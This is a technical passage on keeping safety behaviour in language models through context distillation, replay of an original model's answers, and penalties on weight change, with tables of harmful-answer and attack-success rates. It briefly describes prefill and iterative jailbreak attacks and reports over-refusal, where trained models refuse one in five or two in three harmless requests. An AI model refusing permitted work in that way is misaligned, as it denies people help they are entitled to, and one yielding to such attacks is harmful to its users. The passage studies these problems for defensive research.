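One reason may be that the student is trained on many examples of the task while the teacher's weights stay fixed, which is how Ye and colleagues explain a similar result in mathematics. The examples don't need to be labeled with correct answers. If the teacher usually gives a clear, correct verdict but occasionally makes a mistake on an oddly worded text, the student may learn the usual pattern more easily than the mistakes.

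Their choice of checkpoints also favors the student. They saved a copy of the model every two steps during a 50-step run and averaged the test scores of the three best copies. Wang and colleagues averaged the last three copies instead, and in seven of their eight tests with system prompts, the student scored slightly below the prompted original. A developer should therefore expect distillation to reproduce most of a prompt's benefit but not improve on it.

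After training on the safety prompt, an OPCD student scored about four points higher on medical questions than one trained on the teacher's answers, which fits other evidence that on-policy training causes less forgetting. Freezing the teacher also worked better than updating it along with the student, giving 56.8% accuracy on the medical task instead of 50.0%.

Updating the teacher during training can also make a model less safe. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that compliance with harmful requests can rise when the model being trained is also its own teacher. Compliance did not rise when the researchers froze the teacher and distilled the same 20 safe responses.

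### Distilling an instruction to refuse

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide more useful evidence about harmful answers in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. They used a method called OPSA to distill a strict instruction to refuse into five reasoning models. They compared it with ThinkSafe, which trains the model with ordinary SFT on safe answers that it wrote earlier under a similar instruction. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B.

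| Training | Harmful answers on HarmBench | Refusals of ordinary harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| ThinkSafe | 8.75% | 7.6% |
| OPSA | 0.25% | 20.8% |

OPSA nearly eliminated harmful answers to these requests, but the model also refused one harmless request in five. This was OPSA's worst case, and in the other four models it caused fewer unnecessary refusals than ThinkSafe, averaged over two tests. OPSA also protected Qwen3-1.7B completely against attacks that write the first words of a harmful answer for the model. Attacks that repeatedly revise a request based on the model's answers still succeeded 17.2% of the time, down from 41.3%.

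The teacher gets one instruction for harmful requests, which allows only a refusal, and another for harmless requests, which forbids refusing or adding safety warnings. The developer must sort the training requests in advance, and the student learns to distinguish the two kinds without either instruction. *EOPSA* (2026) uses the same division. A pharmacy that distilled its dose rule could likewise include ordinary questions about prices and deliveries, so that the student doesn't start referring those to a pharmacist too.

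The choice of prompt also matters, because the student has little to learn from a prompt that barely changes the teacher's behavior. Fu and colleagues measured how often each candidate instruction changed the frozen model's answer to a harmful request from unsafe to safe. In Qwen3-1.7B, a mild instruction changed 19% of the answers, and after distillation the model still gave harmful answers to 42% of HarmBench requests on average. A strict instruction changed 66% of the answers, and after distillation the model gave harmful answers to 9% of requests on average. A developer can make the same measurement on a prompt before any training.

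### Putting the prompt back

Wang and colleagues used OPCD to distill prompts or other added text into models' weights, then restored that text to the input. In eight of 14 combinations of model and task, this lowered accuracy and made many correct answers wrong, even though rereading an instruction should make no difference to a model that already follows it.

They call the second effect harm. It is the share of the questions the model gets right without the prompt that it gets wrong with the prompt. The table shows one of the worst cases, Llama-3.2-3B on medical questions. The last row includes an added loss, explained below.

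| Model | Accuracy without prompt | Accuracy with prompt | Prompt effect in points | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.0% | 73.2% | 13.2 | not reported |
| After OPCD | 74.8% | 65.3% | −9.5 | 15.7% |
| After OPCD with the added loss | 74.7% | 75.3% | 0.6 | 1.6% |

After distillation, the model behaved as intended without the prompt but did worse than before with it. The OPCD loss covers only the student's behavior without the prompt. The same weights also determine its behavior with the prompt, which nothing in the objective preserves.

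The added loss, called no-context anchoring, ties the two conditions together:

KL( p1(· | x) ‖ p1(· | s, x) )

This loss trains the prompted student to match the unprompted student. The update treats the unprompted student's outputs as fixed, because otherwise training could make the two match by undoing part of the distillation. The method reuses the responses the student already generated for OPCD, so it needs only one extra pass through the model per training step. In most runs, Wang and colleagues gave this loss half the weight of the distillation loss.

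Training the prompted and unprompted student separately to match the teacher should in theory also make them agree with each other, but accuracy with the prompt fell to about 66% early in training before it recovered.

The anchoring loss equals the average of −D, where D is the prompt effect, over the responses the student gives without the prompt. Anchoring therefore trains the prompt effect toward zero, whereas a loss that preserves the old difference would maintain it. If the average anchoring loss is K, restoring the prompt can change the probability of any particular behavior, such as naming a dose, by at most √(K/2) on average. For example, a loss of 0.02 allows an average change of at most 10 percentage points.

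Anchoring reduced harm in 12 of the 14 combinations, by an average of 7.2 points across all 14. The share of problems the model solved both with and without the prompt rose by 5.3 points. The main exception was a navigation game in which a small student learned from a larger teacher. After ordinary OPCD, the student won 73.4% of games without the added guidance and 86.5% with it. Anchoring lowered the win rate with guidance to 70.1%, because it removed help that the student could still use.

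All of these runs used a single random seed. The harm figures for games and mathematics also include some chance variation because the models sampled their answers. Qwen3-1.7B solved about 62% of math problems with or without its prompt, yet its measured harm was 15.9%. In the medical and safety tests, the models always chose their most likely token, so sampling added no variation to those results.

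### Why Prompt Baking found the opposite

Bhargava and colleagues found that restoring the prompt often strengthened the distilled behavior. On GSM8K, their distilled model scored 81.0% with its worked examples restored, against Meta's published 79.6% for Llama 3 with the same examples. They then repeated the process continuously, using each re-prompted model as the next teacher. This raised accuracy on instruction-following tests by 15% to 40% over the original prompted model.

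Differences between the tests may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose distillation gives the student the teacher's behavior, and the prompt still multiplies the odds of each response as it did before. Restoring the prompt would then apply its effect twice, much like classifier-free guidance with a strength of 2. The pharmacy's model would go from naming a dose 1% of the time to less than 0.01%. For a rule like this, or an instruction to be always sad, a stronger effect gives a better score. A medical prompt that asks for careful analysis doesn't push responses in one simple direction, so applying it twice may disturb answers that were already correct.

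This account doesn't explain the gains on math and coding, where a stronger effect is not necessarily better. The prompts for those tests contained worked examples, which may still have helped because the student had not learned everything in them. Wang and colleagues likewise interpret the cases where the added text still helped as signs of incomplete distillation.

The training also differed. Bhargava and colleagues trained a LoRA correction on the teacher's responses, often briefly, while Wang and colleagues updated all the weights and trained on the student's responses, usually for 100 steps. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the disadvantage of restoring the prompt appeared mostly late in training, so stopping earlier might have avoided some of it. No experiment seems to have varied the prompt, the loss and the length of training one at a time, so a developer who plans to keep using a prompt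 after distilling it needs to test the model with that prompt.

### Losing the switch

Distillation preserves the prompted behavior by replacing the model's old default. If it succeeded for the pharmacy, the prompt would have almost no effect, so the company's own pharmacists could no longer get doses by removing the rule.

The simplest remedy is to keep the original weights and run two models. If the pharmacy trains the distilled behavior as a LoRA adapter, it can store one set of original weights and remove the adapter for its pharmacists. Later training complicates this because any further changes to the weights are learned with the adapter in place, so removing it afterward would leave a combination that nobody has trained or tested.

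Another possibility is to distill the long prompt into a short tag that turns the behavior on. Snell and colleagues tried something similar with four classification tasks. The teacher read each task's full instructions, while the student saw only a number assigned to the task. They then shuffled the numbers and distilled again. The table shows the student's score on each task with the right number and with a wrong one. A low score in the last column is better because it means the student was following the number.

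| Inputs used in distillation | Accuracy with the right number | Accuracy with a wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| Each number with its own task's inputs | 68% | 61% |
| Each number with inputs from all tasks | 70% | 16% |

In the first version, the student mostly recognized the task from the input and ignored the number. Mixing the inputs forced it to use the number.

The pharmacy would need the same kind of mixture. The student would learn from a teacher given the safety rule on dose questions with the tag, and from a teacher without the rule on the same questions without the tag. If all the dose questions in training had the tag, the student could learn to refer every dose question to a pharmacist, even when the tag is absent. This approach shortens the prompt, but the behavior still depends on the tag, so it doesn't help when a user can leave the tag out.

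### Does distilled behavior survive later training better?

No published experiment seems to compare distilled and prompted versions of the same behavior after the same later training. The studies of OPCD, OPSA and anchoring all measure the student soon after distillation, without training it further on another task.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) come closest in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*. They trained base models on 9,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones, and compared different kinds of safe answers to the harmful requests. One version used fixed refusal sentences. Another used answers from a chat model in the same family, which was instructed to analyze how and why each request was harmful. The model being trained never saw this instruction, so the method is a form of context distillation in which the teacher and student are different models. The researchers then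 fine-tuned every model on 10,000 harmless examples.

The table gives the rate of harmful answers just before and after this later training.

| Base model | Fixed refusals, before | Fixed refusals, after | Distilled answers, before | Distilled answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% | 74.8% | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% | 86.5% | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35.1% | 60.6% |

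All three models ended up safer after training on distilled answers than on fixed refusals, but only Llama clearly retained more of its safety. Its log-odds of a harmful answer rose by 1.05 with distilled answers, compared with 1.70 with fixed refusals. In Mistral the two increases were almost equal, and in Qwen the distilled version lost slightly more safety, so the advantage in those two models came mostly from a safer starting point. Distillation still did not make the behavior durable, since every distilled model gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests after later training.

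The researchers argue that fixed refusals are fragile because they are unlike the model's ordinary language. In the part of the network the researchers measured, fixed refusals produced a gradient about eight times as large as natural answers at the start of training. Answers that were more probable under the original model also tended to last better, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.67 within each setting but only 0.28 when the researchers pooled all the results.

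If this explanation is right, the wording of the distilled prompt could affect how long the behavior lasts. An instruction to explain why a request is harmful would produce varied answers tied to the request. Fu and colleagues used an instruction that demands only a brief refusal. It worked very well at first, but it may teach the model the kind of stock phrase that Zhang and colleagues found easy to overwrite. Neither group tested whether the wording has this effect.

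Smaller experiments show that the content of later training matters. Snell and colleagues' second round of distillation replaced the associations from the first because it assigned new tasks to the same numbers. After Bhargava and colleagues distilled two compatible news reports in sequence, the model answered 77.5% of a small set of questions correctly, compared with 80% with both reports in its prompt. Distilled behavior can fail badly when later training directly opposes it, as it did in the constitution-trained models that were later rewarded for harmful answers, although those models' training included documents and RL as well as distillation.

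Distilled behavior may hold up worse than prompted behavior in some cases, because distillation moves it into the model's default behavior, which fine-tuning without a system prompt changes directly. When Lyu and colleagues trained Llama 2 on math without its safety prompt, its refusals weakened much more when it was tested without the prompt than with it. If distilled refusals behave like Llama's ordinary ones, keeping the rule in a separate prompt would protect it better.

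The comparison may reverse when the prompt precedes every later training example. After such training, Llama 2 gave fewer harmful answers without the prompt than with it. A developer who expects others to fine-tune the model with the safety prompt in place might therefore gain more from distillation than one who can leave the prompt out of that training. This is a guess based on one older model whose default refusals did not come from distillation.

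A direct test would start with the original model under its prompt and a distilled model without it, at matching rates of harmful answers. Both would go through the same later training, once with the prompt in the examples and once without. The researchers would then test every model with and without the prompt, using several seeds. Including a distilled model with anchoring would also help. Anchoring trains the model to respond the same way with or without the prompt, so restoring the prompt may no longer work as a backup if later training weakens the distilled behavior.

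## Replaying the original model's answers during later training

Context distillation ends before later training starts, so it can't stop that training from overwriting the distilled behavior. Replay takes place during later training. The developer first has the original model answer a set of inputs, which the developer can choose to bring out the behavior worth keeping, and saves the answers. Each training step then mixes new examples with saved ones, so the model learns the task while still training on its earlier answers.

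### How saved answers act as a penalty

With p1 as the model in training and λ as a weight, the loss is

new-task loss + λ × average of −log p1(y | x) over the saved answers

The second term is the ordinary SFT loss, but it also estimates a KL penalty. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, show this in a few lines. If p0 is the original model, the forward divergence is

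KL(p0 ‖ p1) = average of log p0(y | x) − average of log p1(y | x)

where both averages are over answers sampled from p0. Training can't change the first average, because p0 is frozen. Lowering the SFT loss on a large enough set of saved answers therefore lowers the divergence by the same amount.

The developer can also train on the original model's full next-token probabilities at each position of a saved answer, instead of only the token it chose. Both methods push the model in the same direction on average, but sampled tokens add noise. Suppose the pharmacy's model still refers customers to a pharmacist 99% of the time under its safety prompt, as the original did, and names a dose the other 1%. The replay loss doesn't change the model if it uses full probabilities. With sampled answers, each saved referral pushes the model's score for naming a dose down by 0.01, and each saved answer that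 names a dose pushes it up by 0.99. Referrals are 99 times as common, so these pushes cancel over many examples but may not in a small batch.

### From image classifiers to language models

Replaying a model's original answers is an older idea than chat models. In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) taught an image classifier new categories without access to its old training images. They ran the new images through the original network, recorded the probabilities it gave to the old categories, and trained the network to keep producing those probabilities while it learned the new categories. This preserved accuracy on the old task much better than ordinary fine-tuning did. They noted that images for a new task may not represent the old task well, a problem that turned out to be much worse for chat models.

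A language model can avoid this problem by generating its own inputs. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model on four number tasks in turn, such as adding and sorting. The model forgot nothing if it first generated examples of the earlier tasks and trained on them alongside the new one. Without those examples, its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Verilog, a language for designing computer hardware. For replay, they used text the model generated from an empty prompt. A KL penalty on this text almost eliminated forgetting on three knowledge and science benchmarks. Ordinary SFT on text from another model's training data caused more forgetting than no replay.

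### Teaching new facts without shortening every answer

*InstructReplay* tested replay on chat models that learned new facts from short questions and answers. This is the kind of training that led a model to write a single sentence when asked for a letter. The researchers used three models with about 3 to 4 billion parameters, from the SmolLM, Qwen and Phi families. They trained each model separately on technical documents about energy and engineering and on biomedical articles from 2026, which gave six combinations of model and document set.

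Ordinary fine-tuning changed how the models answered much more than what they knew. It lowered scores by an average of 35 points on four benchmarks that require written answers. On IFEval, a test of precise formatting instructions, the typical answer shrank from 190 words to 20. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, barely changed when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer options instead of having the model write an answer.

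Models whose answers shrank more tended to lose more accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.84 on three benchmarks. The IFEval pass rate fell by 11 points for length requirements, but by at least 55 points for requirements about structure or specific content.

For replay, each original model answered 9,600 general instructions once, split equally among instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, code and translation. Every training step used 32 new facts and 32 saved answers, with λ set to 0.25 and the original model's full probabilities as targets. With replay, the average decline on five general benchmarks fell from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned just as many new facts.

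The researchers also varied what they replayed and how. The table shows averages across the six combinations. "New facts" is the increase in the percentage of test questions about the taught facts that the model answers correctly.

| What the model practices | Target | IFEval change | New facts | Average decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | −44.9 | 15.2 | 28.1 |
| The new factual answers | Full probabilities | −43.3 | 14.0 | 20.6 |
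| Its own text from an empty prompt | Full probabilities | −14.2 | 15.6 | 9.2 |
| A dataset's answers to general instructions | Dataset's tokens | −7.4 | 15.7 | 7.5 |
| Its own answers to general instructions | Sampled tokens | −4.0 | 15.0 | 3.1 |
| Its own answers to general instructions | Full probabilities | −2.6 | 15.5 | 2.4 |

The second row is the closest equivalent of Learning without Forgetting, and it hardly protected instruction following. It also covered only about a tenth as many tokens as the last row, which may explain part of the difference. The third row used exactly as many tokens as the last, so token count can't explain its weaker result. Training on the model's own answers instead of the dataset's, with the same instructions and loss, cut the average decline from 7.5 points to 3.1. Switching from sampled tokens to full probabilities made little further difference. The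 choice of inputs and the source of the answers therefore mattered more than the form of the loss.

Replay also gave a better balance of learning and forgetting than seven other fine-tuning methods in all six combinations. Its lead over the best of them was statistically clear only on the biomedical articles. The benchmarks resembled the replayed instructions, so the decline may not be as small for behavior outside that mixture. The researchers did not test safety.

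### Replay preserves flaws too

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested safety in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions, one after another, and mixed the same 500 safety examples into each task. One version trained the model on the dataset's answers to these examples. Another trained it to match the original model's next-token scores at each token of those answers, and a third did both.

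The table averages three orders of the tasks. Wrong refusals are refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Training | Mistral attack success | Mistral wrong refusals | Llama attack success | Llama wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Match original's scores | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
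| Learn dataset's answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Matching the original's scores kept both models' behavior close to the original. Mistral still answered almost half of the harmful requests, even though the researchers had chosen only replay requests that the original model handled well. Training on the dataset's answers made Mistral far safer but also made it refuse two thirds of the harmless requests. A developer who is satisfied with the original behavior should train the model to match the original's scores. One who wants to change that behavior needs different answers and a test for side effects.

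*GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) combined the two approaches. Each model wrote its own safety questions and answers, and the researchers revised the unsafe answers before mixing the examples into later training at a rate of 10%. Averaged over five tasks, Llama 3 gave harmful answers 0.58% of the time with these examples and 6.28% without them. Using one public safety dataset in the same way raised the rate to 31.60%. The method usually lowered accuracy on the new task only slightly, but Mistral's score on a test of pronouns fell from 82% to 73%.

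### Learning the new task from the model's own answers

Replay adds the original model's answers to later training and leaves the new examples unchanged. On-policy self-distillation changes how the model learns from the new examples. The model trains on its own responses and uses an expert's answer only to guide its predictions.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three tasks and measured its IFEval score after each one. The table includes a repair method in which the model, after SFT, answers general prompts and learns to match the original model's predictions on those answers.

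| Training | IFEval after science | IFEval after tool use | IFEval after medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| SFT | 35.3 | 49.8 | 56.6 |
| SFT, then repair | 52.9 | 59.1 | 67.6 |
| Self-distillation | 66.8 | 71.9 | 72.3 |

Self-distillation preserved much more of the model's ability to follow instructions than SFT did, and taught each new task better. It also seems to avoid some of the damage from short training answers. When a reasoning model was trained on medical answers that had no written reasoning, SFT shortened its responses from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. After self-distillation, its responses averaged 4,180 tokens and its accuracy rose to 43.7%.

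Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) used the same principle without expert answers in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. Their model attempts a programming problem, then rereads its attempt with feedback such as an error message or a correct solution from another attempt. Training moves the model's predictions without the feedback toward those it makes with it. Qwen3-8B solved 48.8% of problems after this training and 41.2% after ordinary RL. Its IFEval score fell from 83.9 to 83.2, compared with 82.2 after ordinary RL and 83.7 after SFT on correct answers that the model wrote with the feedback. These differences are too small to rank the methods.

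IFEval puts its instructions in the user's message, and neither group measured the effect of a system prompt. The pharmacy could include its safety prompt whenever the model makes predictions with a staff member's reply in its context. If the reply names a dose, the prompt might steer the predictions back toward a referral. But the model might also follow the staff member's example, so the pharmacy should still remove replies that name a dose from its data.

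### A replay batch for a system prompt

No published experiment seems to have replayed answers written under a particular system prompt and then measured whether the prompt still worked. *InstructReplay* kept any system prompts that came with its general instructions but did not test their effect. The batch below is an untested design based on these methods and on persona-preserving regularization.

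Suppose each training step has room for eight examples. Four are staff replies, which the pharmacy trains on without its safety prompt, as Lyu and colleagues recommend. The other four are saved answers from the original model:

| Input | Safety prompt | Original model's answer | What it helps preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much ibuprofen can I take? | Present | Refers the customer to a pharmacist | The safety rule |
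| How much ibuprofen can I take? | Absent | Names a dose | The version for pharmacists |
| Do you sell reading glasses? | Present | Answers the question | Ordinary help under the prompt |
| Write a thank-you letter in lowercase. | Absent | Writes the full letter | General instruction following |

As with a KL penalty, replaying answers only with the system prompt, or only without it, leaves the other condition unprotected. Replaying answers from both conditions on the same questions preserves both distributions, and therefore the difference between them, at least on those questions. The pharmacy must also keep each answer with its original input, because training the model without the prompt on a referral it gave with the prompt would be context distillation.

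The third row keeps the model from learning that the safety prompt always calls for a referral. Some evidence supports including such examples. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado raised the share of harmless requests in Mistral's replay set from 30% to 50%, wrong refusals fell by 11 to 15 points, while attack success rose by 1 to 6 points. They used both kinds of target and tested only two task orders.

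The pharmacy also has to decide whether to keep the original model's mistakes. Of 1,000 dose questions answered under the prompt, about ten answers would name a dose. Keeping those answers preserves the old error rate, while removing them trains the model to follow the rule more strictly. Any filter for doses should apply only to answers saved with the prompt, because it would delete most of those saved without it.

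Replay can also be used during RL, as in Shen and colleagues' experiments. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, trained models to work in teams while training them on the original model's answers to general prompts. Scores on mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following changed by less than one point. The training also included a penalty for diverging from a reference model, so these scores don't show how much replay contributed.

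### Coverage, stale answers and conflicting goals

Replay directly constrains the model only on the saved inputs. Fang and colleagues express this by splitting the divergence between the original safety data and its replacement into two parts:

divergence between the two sets of inputs + average divergence between their answers

Even perfect answers leave the first part unchanged. If the pharmacy replays only short English questions, the replay doesn't directly protect the model's answers to dose questions asked in Spanish or late in a long conversation.

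Saved answers also become outdated as the model changes. As with distillation from a teacher's answers, the model may begin its own answers in new ways that the saved ones never correct. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* reports that even training Qwen3-32B on its own outputs lowered its IFEval score. The company attributes this to random variation in the first updates, which moves the model slightly away from the saved data, and to further training on that fixed data, which widens the gap. The developer can instead have the current model write new answers and compare its predictions on them with the original model's, as in the repair method above, but generating these answers makes training slower.

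Ordinary replay takes less computation than self-distillation, which took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and roughly four times as long in the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues. *InstructReplay* still doubled the number of examples in each step and used about ten times as many replayed tokens as new ones. Training on the biomedical articles took at most 2.22 GPU-hours per model, and the same saved answers were used for both subjects.

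A model may also lack the capacity for both old and new behavior. Marek and colleagues found that replay could not prevent forgetting in very small models trained on so much text that they had little capacity left. Larger models with the same initial performance forgot less.

The hardest conflict arises when later training is supposed to change the replayed behavior. The pharmacy wants its model to stop giving the wrong return policy. If the replay set includes questions about returns, the new data teaches one answer and the saved data another. Suppose both appear equally often for the same input, the saved answer is always the old policy, and λ is 0.25. If we treat each policy as a single choice, the loss is

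−log p(new policy) − 0.25 × log p(old policy)

The loss is lowest when the model gives the new policy with probability 1/1.25, or 80%, so one customer in five would still hear the old policy, however long training continued. The pharmacy should therefore remove questions about returns from the replay set or replace their saved answers.

Length is harder to separate from the safety rule. The pharmacy also wants shorter replies, but its saved referrals are as long as the original model's other answers, so replaying them preserves the wordiness too. The pharmacy could have the original model answer the dose questions again with an added request to be brief, then save those answers with only the safety prompt. Training on them would teach the model to be brief without being asked, while the safety rule stays in the prompt. The pharmacy would first have to check that the shorter answers still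 refer customers to a pharmacist.

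## Limiting how the weights change

Replay directly protects a model's behavior only on inputs like the saved ones. Limiting how the weights change doesn't require saved inputs, because if no weights changed, all the model's behavior would stay the same. But the model can't learn a new task without changing some weights, and a small change in the weights can change behavior a lot. The main question is therefore which changes to allow.

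### Penalties on weight change

The simplest method is an L2 penalty toward the starting weights. With θᵢ as a weight during training, θᵢ⁰ as its starting value and λ as the strength of the penalty, the loss is

new-task loss + (λ/2) × Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

This treats all weights alike, although some affect a given behavior far more than others. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) multiplies each term by an importance Fᵢ:

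new-task loss + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

To find Fᵢ, the developer has the original model answer a set of questions. For each answer, a program computes how quickly the answer's log-probability changes as weight i changes, then squares that rate. Fᵢ is the average of these squares.

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at zero. On dose questions, a has an importance of 99 and b an importance of 1. The new task requires a + b to reach 0.1, and any split works equally well. Ordinary training moves both weights by the same amount, and adding a weak L2 penalty doesn't change this. With a weak EWC penalty, training moves b almost exclusively.

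| Training | a | b | ½ × (99a² + b²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, or with L2 penalty | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.125 |
| With EWC penalty | 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.005 |

With EWC, the model learns the task equally well with one twenty-fifth of the damage to the old behavior. This works only because the model can change b instead of a. If the task required a to reach 0.1, with a loss of 50(a − 0.1)² and λ at 1, EWC would stop a at about 0.05, half the change the task needs, and the model would still lose some of the old behavior.

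### How the penalty approximates KL divergence

The last column of the table estimates a KL divergence. If d is the list of changes to the weights, then for small changes

KL(p0 ‖ p1) ≈ ½ × dᵀFd

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of g gᵀ over inputs and the original model's answers, where g is the gradient of an answer's log-probability with respect to the weights. The divergence is zero at d = 0 and can't be negative, so its gradient there is zero and the lowest-order term that can be nonzero is the quadratic one. Forward and reverse KL give the same estimate and differ only for larger changes.

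EWC keeps only the diagonal of F, mainly to save memory. *FisherEdit* (2026), a method for correcting facts in a model, changes a block of roughly 10 million weights, for which the full matrix would have about 100 trillion entries. The diagonal omits interactions between weights. If two equally important weights affect behavior only through their sum, raising both by the same amount does twice the damage that the diagonal predicts. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount does no damage, but EWC still penalizes it.

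F depends on the inputs used to compute it. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines a separate F for each safety skill, averaged over the inputs that test that skill. The pharmacy could likewise compute F on dose questions with its safety prompt in place. The penalty would then approximate a KL penalty on prompted behavior, without needing the prompt or the original model's predictions during later training.

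No published work seems to have computed F with a system prompt for this purpose. Springer and colleagues used 100 safe answers from a public dataset and mention no system prompt. Another untested option is to replace g with the gradient of the prompt effect D, computed as the gradient with the prompt minus the gradient without it. dᵀFd would then estimate the average squared change in D, so the penalty would preserve the difference the prompt makes instead of the prompted behavior.

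The approximation is poor when a model that almost always follows a rule starts to break it often. Suppose one weight directly sets the log-odds of naming a dose. When the model names a dose 1% of the time, the weight's importance is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, compared with 0.25 at a rate of 50%. Going from 1% to 50% changes the log-odds by 4.6. The approximation gives a divergence of 0.10, but the true forward KL is 0.64. Safety may also fail abruptly. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a "safety basin", a region around the original weights where the attack success rate stays low, and finds that safety collapses abruptly outside it.

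In practice, EWC has given uneven protection. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 safety examples, then used LoRA to train it on harmless math problems or code. The table compares EWC with a form of replay that matches the original model's scores on saved safety examples.

| Later training | Attack success after math | Math problems solved | Attack success after code | Coding problems solved |
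|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Replay | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

EWC left the math model unsafe and made the coding model lose more than half of its new skill. Replay preserved safety in both models with a much smaller loss of skill, using safety examples equal to 5% of the task data.

How much the weights change also predicts forgetting less well than how much the outputs change. In the toy image task of Shenfeld and colleagues, KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 58% for the Fisher-weighted change in weights and 34% for the sum of absolute changes.

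### Restricting the direction of an update

LoRA limits the rank of the correction BA, but not its size or direction, so it can still weaken refusals. A developer can add an EWC penalty, but it should apply to the combined correction, because doubling B and halving A leaves the model unchanged but would change a simple penalty on the two matrices. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) converts the Fisher matrix F for the full weights into the Fisher matrix JᵀFJ for A and B, where J describes how the full weights change with A and B. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) applies a Fisher penalty to the part of the correction that lies in safety-critical directions. Removing this penalty raised the paper's measure of safety drift by 17%.

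Safe LoRA projects the correction onto chosen directions. It starts from the difference between an aligned chat model and its unaligned counterpart, W_aligned − W_unaligned, and uses it to define a subspace associated with safety. With P as the projection onto that subspace, the new weights are

W′ = W + P(γBA)

Wang and colleagues, who developed the token-level penalty PACT, included Safe LoRA in their 2026 comparison, in which one in ten training examples was harmful. The table gives attack success on HarmBench and accuracy on the new task.

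| Model and task | Attack success: original | SFT | Safe LoRA | Accuracy: original | SFT | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, math | 9.5% | 87.0% | 9.0% | 73.4% | 75.6% | 72.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, math | 16.0% | 77.0% | 13.0% | 42.8% | 46.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, math | 0.0% | 86.0% | 57.0% | 73.5% | 75.7% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 7.0% | 94.5% | 44.5% | 56.6% | 81.7% | 73.7% |
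| Qwen2.5-7B, film reviews | 7.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 87.2% | 95.9% | 92.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news | 7.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 83.2% | 89.9% | 91.1% |

Safe LoRA kept both Llama models safe, but their math accuracy ended slightly below its starting level, so the projection seems to have removed useful learning along with the harm. It did not protect Qwen during fine-tuning on film reviews or news. Alssum and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 2 with the same share of harmful data. Safe LoRA cut attack success from 76.7% to 24.4% after fine-tuning on math, but only from 78.3% to 72.4% after film reviews. One likely reason is that chat training changes much more than refusals, so the difference between the base and chat models is an imprecise guide to safety.

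*AsFT* (2025), which penalizes updates that leave the safety basin, had results that were just as uneven in the comparison by Wang and colleagues. After math training, attacks succeeded 7% of the time on the smaller Llama model and 95% of the time on the larger one.

A developer can also project each training step. In a method called A-GEM, let g be the gradient of the new-task loss and s the gradient of the loss on saved safety examples. If their dot product is negative, a step that helps the new task would harm safety, so the method replaces g with

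g − (g·s / ‖s‖²) × s

This removes the conflict if the step is small enough. In Alssum and colleagues' experiment with harmless math data, A-GEM held attack success to 0.9%, but attack success reached 16.6% when a tenth of the data was harmful.

Springer and colleagues argue that a projection fixed at the start is unstable. The first updates may avoid the directions that matter for safety, but the new task's gradient changes as the weights move and can turn toward those directions. In their model, movement into them grows with the square of training time t, and the damage grows with the square of that movement. The damage therefore grows as t⁴, so doubling the length of early training multiplies it by 16.

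The proof assumes that the gradient turns in this way. The researchers did not measure the turning, because doing so for large models requires too much computation, but they estimated dᵀFd for models trained on seven datasets. After full fine-tuning, the estimate was generally higher for the datasets that made models more harmful, with one exception. After LoRA, the estimate had no clear relationship to harmfulness, which is a serious limitation because developers use LoRA widely.

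### Averaging the weights from before and after training

Model merging applies the limit after training has finished. With θ_before and θ_after as the two sets of weights, the merged model is

θ_merged = (1 − λ) × θ_before + λ × θ_after

Here λ runs from 0, the original model, to 1, the fully trained one. After LoRA training, merging just multiplies the correction by λ. Under the Fisher approximation, a small update scaled by λ = 0.5 keeps about half of its initial benefit on the new task but only a quarter of its divergence from the original model, which may explain why merging can help.

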